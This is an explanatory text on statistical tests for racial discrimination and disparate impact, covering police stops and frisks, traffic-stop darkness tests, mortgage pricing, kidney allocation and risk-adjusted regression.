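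Sears had also asked applicants whether they had boxed, wrestled or played football. The answers probably differed by sex, but the court found no credible evidence that the resulting "vigor" score had ever kept a woman out of a sales job. If so, leaving out the score could not have biased the regression. Hersch and Bullock also examined 78 published employment cases and found that plaintiffs were much less likely to win when the court recognised a common criticism of their statistics. Some of those criticisms may have been valid, so this result does not show how often courts were wrong.

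### Police stops in New York

Gelman, Fagan and Kiss (2007), in *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy*, applied the benchmark approach to pedestrian stops between January 1998 and March 1999. Police recorded about 175,000 stops, although the article's abstract gives 125,000. Black people made up 51% of those stopped and 26% of the city's population. Hispanic people made up 33% of those stopped and 24% of the population. The police commissioner, Howard Safir, had said that the racial distribution of stops reflected that of known violent crime suspects.

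To test that defence, Gelman and colleagues compared stops with arrests in the previous year, which served as a proxy for each group's share of crime. Citywide, police stopped Black people 23% more often than white people relative to arrests, and Hispanic people 39% more often. Those figures could still mislead if police made more stops in some neighbourhoods but treated everyone there alike. The main analysis therefore compared groups within each of the city's 75 precincts. It modelled the number of stops of group e in precinct p as a Poisson count, a standard model for counts of events, with an average of

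(15/12) × arrests × exp(μ + α_e + β_p + ε_ep).

The fraction 15/12 scales a year of arrests to fifteen months of stops. The term μ sets the overall level, β_p allows for precincts where police stop everyone more often, and ε_ep captures the remaining variation. The quantity of interest is α_e, the group's own effect. In precincts where fewer than a tenth of residents were Black, the estimates of α_e for violent crime were 0.40 for Black people and −0.53 for white people. The estimated stop rate for Black people was therefore exp(0.93), or about 2.5, times the rate for white people.

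Controlling for precinct made the disparities larger. For suspected violent crimes, police stopped Black people about 2.5 times as often as white people with the same arrest numbers, and Hispanic people 1.9 times as often. For weapons offences, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6. These two categories covered more than two-thirds of stops. For property crimes, police stopped Black people somewhat less often than white people relative to arrests. The main pattern held when the analysis used only the stops that officers were required to record.

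This is good evidence against Safir's explanation, but weaker evidence of disparate treatment. The analysis counts stops by group and precinct, so it cannot compare two people who behaved alike in front of an officer. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of offending. If police arrested Black people too readily in 1997, the benchmark overstates Black offending and the true disparity is larger than the estimate. If arrests are a poor guide to the behaviour that attracts suspicion on the street, the estimate could be too high or too low.

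The state attorney general's office had also reviewed officers' written reasons for a sample of stops, and judged that 15% did not amount to reasonable suspicion. The share was similar for every ethnic group. This does not refute the other finding, because a group that police stop more often also experiences more unjustified stops, and the officers wrote the reasons themselves. Gelman and colleagues did not conclude that the police had discriminated.

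### Comparing daylight with darkness

Grogger and Ridgeway developed the veil-of-darkness test to check for racial bias in traffic stops without estimating who was on the road. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if they use race to choose whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

Different people drive at noon and at midnight, so the test uses the changing length of the day to compare stops at the same clock time in daylight and in darkness. In Oakland, 6:30 p.m. is light in summer and dark in winter, but many of the same commuters are driving home. Grogger and Ridgeway limited the main comparison to stops between 5:19 and 9:06 p.m., when it can be light or dark depending on the date. They excluded the roughly half hour of twilight after sunset.

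The test statistic is an odds ratio,

K = [p_light / (1 − p_light)] ÷ [p_dark / (1 − p_dark)],

where p is the Black share of stopped drivers. Profiling of Black drivers would make K greater than 1. A regression of the driver's race on darkness and clock time gives an estimate of K that compares stops at the same time of day.

The data covered stops that Oakland police reported between June and December 2003. Of 6,563 usable records, 1,130 fell within the evening period. Black drivers made up 52% of the evening stops made in daylight and 57% of those made after dark, whereas profiling predicts a higher share in daylight. After adjustment for clock time, the logarithm of K was −0.11 (standard error 0.14), which gives a K of about 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7 to 1.2. Adding controls for neighbourhood hardly changed the estimate. The result gives no sign of profiling,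 but it does not rule out a modest amount.

The test works only if darkness makes race harder to see, though it need not hide it completely. Street lighting weakens the test by pushing K towards 1, and so does officers' guessing a driver's race from the car. A null result is therefore weaker evidence against profiling in a well-lit city. The racial mix of drivers whom police could stop at a given clock time must also be the same in light and darkness. This assumption would fail if Black drivers who expected profiling drove more carefully when officers could see them. Black drivers would then make up a smaller share of daylight stops, which could hide profiling.

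Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) question whether larger disparities after dark indicate discrimination in favour of Black drivers. They note that two applications of the test found this pattern in cities whose police departments had faced substantial criticism for discriminating against minority motorists. The test can also indicate discrimination against Black drivers. Ankney reports in *5-Year Study Shows Police Stop Black Drivers Less Often at Night* that Stanford researchers examined 95 million traffic-stop records and found that police were less likely to stop Black drivers after dark.

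Independent monitors estimated that officers in Oakland had failed to report as many as 70% of vehicle stops early in the study period. The test is still valid if reporting rates differ between Black and other drivers, as long as those rates do not change with darkness. If the officers who profiled drivers also failed to file reports, the missing records would be disproportionately daytime stops of Black drivers, and the test would understate profiling.

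### When biased stops hide biased force

The veil-of-darkness test is used to detect discrimination in the decision to stop someone. Many other studies look only at people who were stopped, and compare how often police search members of each group or use force against them. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that if race affected who was stopped, this comparison can hide discrimination in the searches and uses of force.

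Suppose officers come across 100 white and 100 Black people in the same mix of circumstances. In each group, 20 people are involved in serious incidents, and officers stop all of them. The other 80 in each group are doing something trivial, and officers stop 40 of the Black people but none of the white people. In serious incidents, officers use force against 50% of the white people and 70% of the Black people. They also use force against 10% of the Black people they stop for something trivial.

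| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People encountered | 100 | 100 |
| Stopped in serious incidents | 20 | 20 |
| Stopped in trivial incidents | 0 | 40 |
| Uses of force, serious incidents | 10 | 14 |
| Uses of force, trivial incidents | 0 | 4 |
| Force as a share of recorded stops | 50% | 30% |

The officers discriminated both in whom they stopped and in how they used force. Yet in police records, which list only the stops, they appear to have treated Black people more gently. The trivial stops lower the rate of force among Black people who were stopped, and the records contain no comparable white people because officers did not stop them.

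Under certain assumptions, Knox and colleagues show that the effect of race among the minority civilians whom police stopped is

recorded gap + ρ × white rate of force,

where ρ is the share of those stops that would not have happened if the person had been white. In the example, ρ is 40 out of 60, so the effect is −20 + (2/3 × 50), or about 13 percentage points. A direct count agrees. Officers used force against 18 of the 60 Black people they stopped. Had those 60 been white, officers would have used force against 10, all in serious incidents. The eight extra uses of force are 13% of 60.

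The formula assumes that officers record every use of force and would stop a minority civilian in any circumstances where they would stop a white civilian. It also assumes that, after adjusting for the available controls, officers encounter both groups in comparable circumstances. Even then, researchers cannot estimate ρ from records of stops alone. Knox and colleagues took a value for ρ from the earlier New York study, whose estimates implied that differences in arrest rates could not explain 32% of stops of Black people.

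They used it to re-examine about five million New York stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed in a study published in 2019. The conventional method implied that about 10% of the 779,894 uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians would not have occurred had those civilians been white. The corrected figure was 39%. For pushing Hispanic civilians against a wall, the conventional estimate was 2.4 extra cases per 1,000 encounters, which could have been due to chance. The corrected estimate was at least 22. They first misreported this as 26 and fixed the error in an *Erratum* (2020). In a *Corrigendum* (2026), they disclosed that some estimates for Black civilians had used a ρ of 0.35 instead of the stated 0.32, which changed the results only slightly.

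The direction of the correction is more certain than its size. The value of ρ comes from stops made several years earlier and relies on arrests as a measure of crime, so any error in that benchmark also affects the 39%. To get better data on traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to record a random sample of passing cars. Researchers could then match the number plates to police records to identify both the drivers officers stopped and those they did not, who are missing from the current data.

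### When a different person makes the later decision

Gaebler and colleagues reply that biased selection does not invalidate every later comparison. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a file and decides whether to charge someone police have arrested. The arrest may have depended on the race the officer perceived, but it happened before the prosecutor saw the file. An analyst studying only the prosecutor's decision can therefore treat the arrest and the contents of the file as already fixed. The analyst can then imagine changing only the race stated in the file, as in a paired test.

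Omitted variables can still bias the estimate. If the analyst has everything in the file that influenced the prosecutor, and the data include comparable people of both races, the regression correctly measures the prosecutor's discrimination even when the arrests were discriminatory. Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated data in which both police and prosecutors discriminated. An analysis that included criminal history and the officer's report estimated the prosecutors' discrimination accurately at every level of bias in arrests. When they left out the officer's report, the estimates were too low, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time.

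They then examined charging decisions on felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the 14,686 Black people and 50% of the 11,232 white people. After controlling for the alleged offence, criminal history and other case details, the estimated charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black people than for white people, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. In a similar regression, men were 2.5 points more likely to be charged than comparable women. The data lacked some of what prosecutors saw, such as forensic evidence, and a missing factor as informative as the alleged offence could have changed the result for race.

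The two groups are largely answering different questions. Knox and colleagues mainly want to know whether the whole encounter would have gone differently for a white person, who might never have been stopped. Gaebler and colleagues want to know how one decision maker treated the cases that arrived. In the policing example, an analyst who knew which incidents were serious could find the 20-point gap in the use of force in those incidents, but could not count the four uses of force in trivial incidents as an effect of race, because the records contain no white people in trivial incidents for comparison.

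Knox and colleagues have a stronger argument when the same officer makes both decisions. An officer's sense of threat can prompt both the stop and the force, and written records seldom capture it. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that police use of force is a hard case for their method. The method works best when a second person decides from a file that the analyst can also read. If a personnel department screens applicants and a manager then chooses from the remaining files, an analyst with those files can test the manager's decisions for discrimination, but the result would not rule out discrimination in the screening.

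A race coefficient of zero also would not show that the file was fair. If officers exaggerate their reports about Black suspects, a prosecutor who believes every report equally will still have a coefficient of zero. Substantial inequality can also remain when prosecutors treat people equally at this stage. In the county's drug cases, prosecutors charged 748 of 1,637 people accused of possessing controlled substances, at nearly identical rates for Black and white people. Yet 62% of those they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

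## Which controls to leave out when testing for disparate impact

In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff usually challenges one of the factors that influenced the decision. An analyst who controls for that factor compares only people who are alike in that respect, so the estimate leaves out the effect the plaintiff complains of, a problem Ayres calls included-variable bias.

Ayres made this argument in a 2005 article and a 2010 working paper. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) quotes his example from *Griggs*. Suppose an analyst ran a regression on Duke Power's hiring decisions and controlled for whether each applicant had finished high school. The control would probably have reduced the racial gap. But the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the diploma requirement kept Black people out, and comparing applicants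 with the same schooling cannot settle that. A large reduction would help the plaintiffs, because it would show that the requirement accounted for much of the gap.

### Ayres's worked example

In his 2014 brief, Ayres worked through a similar case with made-up data. An employer considers 800 white and 200 Black applicants for maintenance jobs. It makes offers only to qualified applicants with a diploma, although the diploma has nothing to do with the work. Ayres assumed that 95% of white applicants and 87% of Black applicants are qualified, and that 84% and 72%, respectively, have diplomas. Within each race, qualified applicants are no more likely than others to have a diploma.

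| Controls in the regression | Estimated difference in a Black applicant's chance of an offer |
|---|---|
| Qualified, diploma | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Qualified | −10.6 points |

The first result is correct for disparate treatment, because the employer ignored race. To measure disparate impact, the second is the right one, and it shows that equally qualified Black applicants were 10.6 percentage points less likely to get an offer. This gap is slightly smaller than the 12-point difference in diploma rates because the average includes unqualified applicants, whom the employer rejected regardless of race.

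Ayres then checked whether dropping the diploma had changed the race coefficient by more than chance would explain. He subtracted the first regression's race coefficient from each Black applicant's result and reran the second regression. The new race coefficient was −11.0 points and statistically significant. This step ties the gap to a particular practice, the diploma rule, as Title VII requires. It treats the first coefficient as exact, but that matters little here because the coefficient's standard error is only 0.9 points.

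Ayres kept the control for qualifications. If he had dropped it too, the gap would have included the difference in qualifications, which the employer was entitled to consider.

### The diploma rule at the invented employer

For the invented employer, the race coefficient was zero with a control for the diploma and −0.15 without it, the gap between hiring rates of 30% and 15%. The second figure equals the effect of a diploma on the chance of being hired times the difference in diploma rates:

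0.5 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.15.

This is the formula for omitted-variable bias. The −0.15 would be an error in a disparate treatment test, but in a disparate impact test it measures the diploma rule's effect on Black applicants as a group.

Whether that effect was unjustified depends on whether diploma holders do the job better, which the employer's file cannot show. In court, the missing evidence would count against the employer, which has to prove business necessity. Outside court, an analyst can report that the diploma rule accounts for the whole 15-point gap and that nobody has shown that the diploma matters for the work.

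Included-variable bias can also work against the employer. If more Black than white applicants held an irrelevant credential that the employer rewarded, controlling for it would remove a real advantage from the estimate and overstate the harm to Black applicants.

### Which factors count as justified

Mortgage lending is one of the easier settings for this test, because lenders record the factors they consider relevant to risk. Ayres, Klein and West describe a class action against Wells Fargo in *The Rise and (Potential) Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation*. The bank priced each loan with a formula based on the borrower's credit characteristics, then let its loan officers and outside brokers add a markup and earn a commission on it. The plaintiffs argued that these markups fell most heavily on Black and Hispanic borrowers.

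Their expert, Howell Jackson, ran four regressions on about 5.7 million loans. The gaps below are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the annual rate.

| Controls | Black borrowers compared with white | Hispanic borrowers compared with white |
|---|---|---|
| None | +67 | +25 |
| Month the rate was set | +63 | +25 |
| Month and credit score | +26 | +13 |
| Month, credit score and the bank's other underwriting factors | +10 | +6 |

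Jackson did not control for the markup because it was the practice the plaintiffs were challenging. The other controls removed about 85% of the gap for Black borrowers, so an analyst who dropped all of them would have attributed a gap more than six times as large to discretionary pricing as Jackson did. He estimated that the gaps that remained after these controls would cost minority borrowers $627 million over five years.

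His list of controls is open to dispute. It included the type of loan, any penalty for early repayment, and how fully the borrower had documented the application. Other lawsuits treated repayment penalties and missing documentation as potentially predatory terms that lenders imposed disproportionately on minority borrowers. The Justice Department also found that, among borrowers who came to Wells Fargo through brokers, the odds of getting a subprime loan rather than a prime one were 2.9 times as high for Black borrowers as for similar white borrowers. If brokers steered people into worse loans, controlling for the type of loan hides part of the harm, and the estimate of 10 basis points is too low. The estimate may also be too high if the bank had a legitimate measure of risk that Jackson lacked.

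Because American neighbourhoods are segregated, ZIP codes are closely related to race, which is a reason to leave them out of the controls. But Jung and colleagues point out that a ZIP code may also carry legitimate information about the decision, in which case dropping it would be a mistake. Some proxies for a protected trait are so clear that nobody should control for them, even in a disparate treatment test. Jung and colleagues give the example of vocal register, which is a close proxy for sex.

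A disparate treatment test should not control for every factor an employer can think of, either. Ayres notes that the law does not allow decision makers to cite factors afterwards that played no part in the decision. He adds that more controls do not make a result more reliable, and that too many similar variables can make the estimates unstable.

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a stricter rule than plausible justification. They start from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a prison system set minimum heights and weights to get strong guards. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a business necessity, but found no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required.

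Under their proposal, an analyst would take people whose height and strength are both known and split the variation in height into a part that tracks strength and a remainder. Height fails the test if the remainder is correlated with sex. That would happen if women were shorter than equally strong men, and a height rule would then exclude some women who were strong enough. Height would fail even if taller people were stronger on average. A direct measure of strength could pass, even if it led the prison to hire fewer women.

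The diploma at the invented employer would fail the rule, since it is unrelated to job performance and more common among white applicants. But an analyst needs a good measure of performance to apply the rule. Bartlett and colleagues describe a health insurer's algorithm that measured how sick patients were by the cost of their past care. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for white patients with the same illnesses, so a factor could predict cost well and still understate how sick Black patients were.

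### Capping a control

Some factors deserve weight, but less than the decision maker gave them. Ayres proposed capped coefficients for these factors. The analyst keeps each factor in the regression but limits its effect to what the evidence justifies.

The invented employer gave diploma holders a 50-point advantage, since it hired half of them and nobody else. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that evidence justified an advantage of 10 points. The analyst would subtract 0.10 from the result of every applicant with a diploma, counting a hire as 1 and a rejection as 0, and then compare the averages. The white average falls from 30% to 24%, because 60% of white applicants have diplomas. The Black average falls from 15% to 12%, because 30% of Black applicants have them. The remaining gap is 12 points, so 3 of the original 15 points are justified and 12 are not. In general,

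unjustified gap = (advantage given − advantage justified) × difference in diploma rates.

| Advantage the evidence justifies | Justified part of the gap | Unjustified part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 3 | 12 |
| 30 points | 9 | 6 |
| 50 points | 15 | 0 |

Leaving out the diploma control is the same as capping the allowed advantage for a diploma at zero, while controlling for it in the usual way accepts whatever advantage the employer chose to give.

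Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, reports an example from a talk Ayres gave at Harvard. Car loans to borrowers who have not supplied full documents may cost the lender more to arrange, so missing paperwork is a plausible control, but it is also correlated with race. Ayres suggested asking financial experts for a generous estimate of the extra cost and treating only that much of the extra charge as justified. In his example, these loans carried an extra charge more than three times a reasonable estimate of the cost. An ordinary control would have treated the whole charge as justified. In the same talk, he questioned controls with no plausible justification, such as the number of complaints against the officer in a Los Angeles study of police stops.

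Capping works better for prices than for decisions to accept or reject someone. If missing documents cost a lender $100, the lender can add $100 to the price. A cap on the hiring advantage from a diploma is harder to set. Suppose diploma holders had an 80% chance of doing the job well and everyone else had a 70% chance. An employer that knew nothing else about its applicants would get the best workforce by filling every post with diploma holders, so the 10-point difference in performance does not imply a 10-point difference in the chance of being hired. An analyst who capped the hiring advantage at 10 points would need another reason to limit how far the employer can act on a small difference.

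Jung and colleagues also think specific caps are hard to set and defend. They instead estimate each person's risk from all the available factors and control for that estimate alone, so a factor counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

### Who gets a kidney

Ayres also applied the impact argument to the allocation of donated kidneys. In 1990, more than 18,000 Americans were on waiting lists for a kidney, and fewer than 8,200 received one. The others depended on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the patient's blood, usually three times a week for three or four hours at a time.

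The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which ran the allocation system under a federal contract from 1986, gave kidney patients priority if their tissue matched the donor's. Matching compares antigens, proteins on the surface of cells that help the immune system recognise foreign tissue. A closer match was supposed to make the body less likely to reject the kidney. If a patient anywhere in the country matched on all six antigens, that patient got the kidney, even if others had waited longer. UNOS allocated most other kidneys locally by points. *Stumbling Toward Equity* (Dooley and Gaston, 1998) reports that patients could get up to 10 points for matching but only half a point for each year on the list, so the maximum for matching was worth 20 years of waiting.

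Ayres, Dooley and Gaston (1993) argued in *Unequal Racial Access to Kidney Transplantation* that this system had an unjustified disparate impact. Antigens are distributed differently among racial groups, and white people donated almost 90% of kidneys. Black people made up about 12% of the population but 34% of patients with kidney failure. Black patients waited an average of 13.9 months for a first transplant, compared with 7.6 months for white patients. In 1988, 7.2% of white dialysis patients and 4.0% of Black dialysis patients received a kidney from a dead donor.

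Antigen matching did not cause all of this difference. Ayres and colleagues cite a study that adjusted for health and found that Black men were 78% as likely as white men to get onto a waiting list, and Black women 67% as likely. Their comparison of all dialysis patients therefore includes the effect of a barrier that came before matching. They also calculated that Black donation, which some people hoped would solve the problem, would have to rise to five times its existing rate, more than four times the white rate, to bring the Black share of donors up to the Black share of the waiting list.

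An analyst studying these decisions must choose whether to control for match quality. Controlling for it would shrink the racial gap, much as it did in Duke Power's case. If the analyst leaves it out, the estimate would include the effect of the matching rule, and the analyst would still have to find out whether the rule was justified.

Ayres and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking that most transplant matching was not justified. They tentatively concluded that new drugs that suppress the immune system seemed to have made transplant survival much less dependent on matching. They also judged that fairness to Black patients outweighed whatever small benefit matching still offered.

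They proposed keeping priority for patients who matched on all six antigens, because the evidence of a benefit was strongest for them. Partial matches would have counted for less and waiting time for more. Patients with rare antigens, who had less than a 10% chance of qualifying for a matching preference, would have received extra points. UNOS already made allowances for some patients who were hard to match by reserving most kidneys from type O donors for type O recipients, who cannot accept any other kind.

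In 1995, UNOS increased the points for waiting time. Bornholz and Heckman describe the reform as bonus points for "rare" matches. Dooley and Gaston, who had helped write the proposal, give a more specific account. They say UNOS responded by changing how it treated waiting time, and they cite the amended policies.

Their figures for the following years show little improvement in access. Black patients made up 35% of the waiting list and received 22% of kidneys from dead donors, about the same share as in 1988. In 1995, fewer than 15% of Black patients with kidney failure had a working transplant, compared with 34% of white patients. Among people who joined the list in 1992, the average wait was 900 days for Black patients and 483 days for white patients. These figures are too early to measure the full effect of the 1995 change, and some of those patients received transplants before it. Unequal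 access was still a concern in 2022, when the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* included a chapter on confronting and eliminating inequities in organ transplantation generally.

### Bornholz and Heckman's objections

Bornholz and Heckman's main objection is that a regression that omits controls measures a disparity rather than discrimination. If an omitted trait affects productivity and differs between the groups, the race coefficient will reflect that difference even when the employer treats equally productive people alike.

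They find three versions of the test in Ayres's paper. In the first, the analyst leaves out the factors used in the practice under challenge. The second leaves out every non-racial factor. The third keeps the factors that have a valid justification and may cap their effects. The objection is decisive against the second version. In the Wells Fargo figures, a 67-point gap in rates would be mistaken for discrimination without controls, although credit scores and other underwriting factors account for most of it. The first version can show the effect of a practice, but not whether the practice is justified.

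The third version, which Ayres used in the 2014 brief, answers most of this objection. If a factor has nothing to do with the work, the difference it causes between the groups is the unjustified impact, and the analyst should keep that difference in the estimate by not controlling for the factor. But someone still has to decide which factors are justified, because the regression can't determine that.

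Bornholz and Heckman show how easily an outsider could get this wrong. Ayres imagined a hospital that refused to list transplant patients without a high school diploma, and he treated the rule as unjustified. They reply that transplant patients must follow complicated instructions, take drugs on schedule and notice changes in their symptoms, which educated people might do better. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a hospital would need evidence for it. Duke Power could also have said that educated workers were better workers, and it lost its case because it had never properly checked.

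Bornholz and Heckman's own statistical model also partly supports capping. Suppose training makes people more productive, and people who were already more productive get more training. If the analyst cannot measure that earlier difference, the regression overstates the effect of training. If Black workers also get less training, the regression then predicts too low an outcome for them, which can make an employer who treats everyone alike appear to favour Black workers. Bornholz and Heckman would correct this with an instrumental variable, something that affects how much training people get but has no other connection with productivity. Capping the estimated effect of training at its true value would remove the same error, if anyone knew that value.

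Because the kidney case has no agreed equivalent of business necessity, Bornholz and Heckman suggest judging the system by the years of useful life it produces. Kidneys would then go to the best matches first, and the last Black and the last white patient to receive one should expect equally good results. By this standard, a system would discriminate against white patients if it gave a kidney to a Black patient who would keep it for five years rather than to a white patient who would keep it for ten.

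That example assumes that a match makes a large difference, which Ayres and his co-authors denied for partial matches. Dooley and Gaston say that their proposals always allowed for demonstrably better outcomes, even when this favoured white patients. Bornholz and Heckman also report that the materials used to identify antigens were developed mainly in white populations and are less reliable in Black patients. This raises the question of subgroup validity, which is whether a characteristic predicts the outcome equally well in each group. If the test for a match is less accurate for Black patients, there is less reason to use it to ration kidneys.

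Bornholz and Heckman have a better case against the argument from fairness. They say Ayres's 2005 paper also considered asking employers to sacrifice some of their legitimate interests to reduce a disparity. They reply that the law requires no such sacrifice, since an alternative practice has to serve the employer's legitimate needs equally well. A cap that reflects the best estimate of what a factor is worth is therefore a way of measuring unjustified impact, but a deliberately lower cap builds in a view about how much efficiency to give up for equality, and the analyst should say so.

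If Black patients chose dialysis more often, an analyst studying transplants must also decide whether to control for that choice. Bornholz and Heckman think it may be right to respect the choice even if it came from distrust caused by past discrimination. Dooley and Gaston say there is little evidence that preferences explain the gap in transplants.

### Whether the new rule cost lives

Bornholz and Heckman also claim the change in the kidney rules led to more deaths among Black patients. They say Medicaid paid for only two years of anti-rejection drugs, and that when the payments ended, some Black patients stopped taking the drugs and died. They don't give a source or the number of deaths.

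The evidence may not support this claim. Patients with good matches also need drugs to prevent rejection, so a limit on payment for those drugs could harm them under either rule. Medicaid's role is also unclear, since Medicare paid for more than 92% of kidney transplants in 1988. Patients whose transplants fail can often return to dialysis, and Ayres and colleagues noted that for most candidates the choice of who got a kidney was not a matter of life or death. Figures for the mid-1990s also show no sign that the reform quickly moved many kidneys to Black patients, although match quality could have changed even if the number of transplants did not.

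The claim also leaves out deaths among patients waiting for a transplant. Dooley and Gaston argue that survival is worse on dialysis than after a transplant. If they are right, some Black patients would have died while waiting under the old rule, and a fair comparison has to include those deaths.

Dooley and Gaston describe a 1997 simulation that is the closest thing to a direct comparison in this dispute. It used transplant records to compare several ways of allocating kidneys. A rule that gave priority to Black patients produced the smallest racial difference in waiting times and ranked second on expected quality-adjusted years of life. This suggests that access can be made more equal without losing many years of life. But UNOS adopted a different rule, and a simulation cannot show how many patients died after 1995. The claim about deaths is therefore unsupported, though not disproved.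 To test it, researchers would need to compare the survival of all Black candidates before and after the change, including those who never received a kidney.

### What the analyst has to know

A disparate impact test is easier to run than a disparate treatment test in one respect, because the analyst does not need data on factors that had no justification.

In the earlier example, an employer favoured applicants with a reference from a former manager. An analyst who could not see the references found a 12-point gap in hiring and wrongly reported disparate treatment. If references do not predict how well people work, the same 12 points are the correct estimate of unjustified impact, and the analyst does not need the reference data to calculate it.

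If references do predict good work, the analyst needs to know how much weight they deserve. Suppose they justified an advantage of 20 points instead of the 60 the employer gave. White applicants were 20 points more likely to have a reference, so 4 of the 12 points would be justified and 8 would not. The analyst would need to know how common references were in each group and have evidence, from this employer or a similar one, of how people with and without them performed.

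## Comparing people with the same estimated risk

Choosing controls is hard because most factors are neither clearly relevant to the decision nor clearly irrelevant. Jung and colleagues point out that even at Duke Power, a diploma was probably a weak sign of how well someone would work.

Risk-adjusted regression is their alternative to judging such factors one by one. It compares members of different groups who have the same estimated risk. They have revised the method over several versions of their paper, and a later version checks for hidden factors differently from the 2019 version.

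### The three steps

The first step is to estimate risk. The analyst takes the people the decision maker chose, whose outcomes are known, and fits a model that predicts the outcome from everything recorded about them. The analyst then uses the model to estimate the risk of everyone else:

risk of person i = P(outcome if chosen | everything recorded about person i).

This model only has to predict well, so it can be as complicated as the analyst likes.

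In the second step, the analyst regresses the decision on group and estimated risk, with no other controls. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, give a simple form:

P(chosen) = α_group + γ × risk.

The difference between two groups' values of α is the gap in decision rates between people with the same estimated risk. The 2019 version by Jung and colleagues uses odds instead:

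log[p / (1 − p)] = θ_group + g(risk),

where p is the chance of being chosen and g is a function that lets decisions rise with risk in a curve or in steps. With θ set to zero for white people, exp(θ) for another group is its odds of being chosen relative to white people of equal risk.

The third step tests how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the result. This is necessary because the first step assumes ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those the decision maker chose and those it passed over would have had the same outcomes on average. This assumption can easily fail, for example if a police officer searches people because of evasive answers that nobody writes down. The people searched would then be more likely to carry a weapon than people with the same recorded characteristics who were not searched, and the model would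 overstate the risk of those the officer let go.

Analysts disagree about whether to include race in the risk model. Jung and colleagues included it in 2019 because leaving out a protected trait can make the estimates less accurate. Grossman and colleagues warn that including it may hide statistical discrimination, since the analyst then accepts race as a legitimate predictor. In the New York data described below, including race barely changed the estimated risks.

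### How one estimate caps every factor

Jung and colleagues present their method as a formal version of Ayres's capped coefficients. To see the connection, suppose that two factors predict the outcome:

risk = p₀ + p₁X₁ + p₂X₂.

Putting this into the regression for the decision gives

P(chosen) = α_group + γp₀ + γp₁X₁ + γp₂X₂.

An ordinary regression gives X₁ and X₂ whatever weights best fit the employer's decisions. Here their weights must be in the ratio p₁ to p₂, the ratio in which they predict the outcome. If X₂ doesn't predict the outcome, its weight is zero, and any racial gap from the employer's reliance on it stays in the estimate. The analyst doesn't have to work out and defend a separate cap for each factor.

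At the invented employer, every applicant has a 70% chance of doing the job well, and therefore the same risk. Adjusting for risk leaves the whole 15-point gap between the hiring rates of white applicants (30%) and Black applicants (15%). Black applicants' odds of being hired were 0.41 times those of white applicants. Leaving out the diploma gave the same gap, but that required a judgement that the diploma was irrelevant, whereas risk adjustment requires evidence about performance.

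The employer's file does not contain that evidence, so the risk model could be trained only on diploma holders. To estimate 70% for the other applicants, the analyst would have to assume that a diploma makes no difference to how well someone does the job, which is what the two sides disagree about.

The method also limits the effects of the factors only relative to one another. Suppose applicants with a diploma had a 70% chance of doing the job well and those without had a 69% chance. Comparing people with the same risk would then mean comparing people with the same diploma status, and the estimated gap would fall from 15 points to zero. The regression would count a 50-point hiring advantage as justified by a one-point difference in performance, because it estimates γ from the employer's own decisions. Capping the diploma's advantage at one point, as Ayres's method allows, would leave 14.7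 points unjustified.

A risk-adjusted gap of zero is defensible if the one-point difference in estimated risk is real, but that difference could also be an accident of the data. Before relying on a small risk-adjusted gap, an analyst should check how much the estimated risks really differ, especially if one factor drives both the decisions and the estimates.

### Weapon frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They studied officers' decisions to frisk people they had already stopped, which means patting down their outer clothing. An officer may frisk someone believed to have a weapon, so the decision has a narrow purpose, and police records show whether the officer found one. Officers also had to fill in a form with the suspected crime, the location and the reasons for the stop, such as a "suspicious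 bulge" or "furtive movements".

In the 2019 version, Jung and colleagues trained the risk model on the frisks among about one million stops in 2008 and 2009. They then used it to estimate the risk that each person stopped in 2010 and 2011 was carrying a weapon, including the people officers did not frisk. The average estimated risk was 2.7% for white people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people. Yet officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

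| What the 2019 analysis adjusted for | Black people's odds of a frisk relative to white people's | Hispanic people's odds relative to white people's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | about 2.0 | about 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, precinct and type of location | about 2.0 | about 1.6 |

The odds of a frisk are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk, so when frisks are common, an odds ratio exaggerates the relative difference between two frisk rates. Frisk rates of 57% and 44% give an odds ratio of about 1.7, although officers frisked Black people only 1.3 times as often.

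The regression with every control gives the smallest gap because it adjusts for whatever officers relied on, whether or not it predicted risk. "Furtive movements", for example, were correlated with race but poorly predicted who had a weapon. Adjusting for risk makes the gap larger than the raw one because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked a larger share of the white people they stopped than of the Black or Hispanic people.

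Jung and colleagues checked the method on ten million artificial stops. They based each person's chance of being frisked on the recorded factors, weighted roughly as real officers had weighed them, and gave race no direct effect. The data therefore contained no disparate treatment, but the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. In a sample of 100,000 stops, a regression with all the controls found similar frisk rates across groups. Risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true ratios. This is good evidence that the method measures what it is meant to when the records contain nearly everything that matters, as the artificial ones did.

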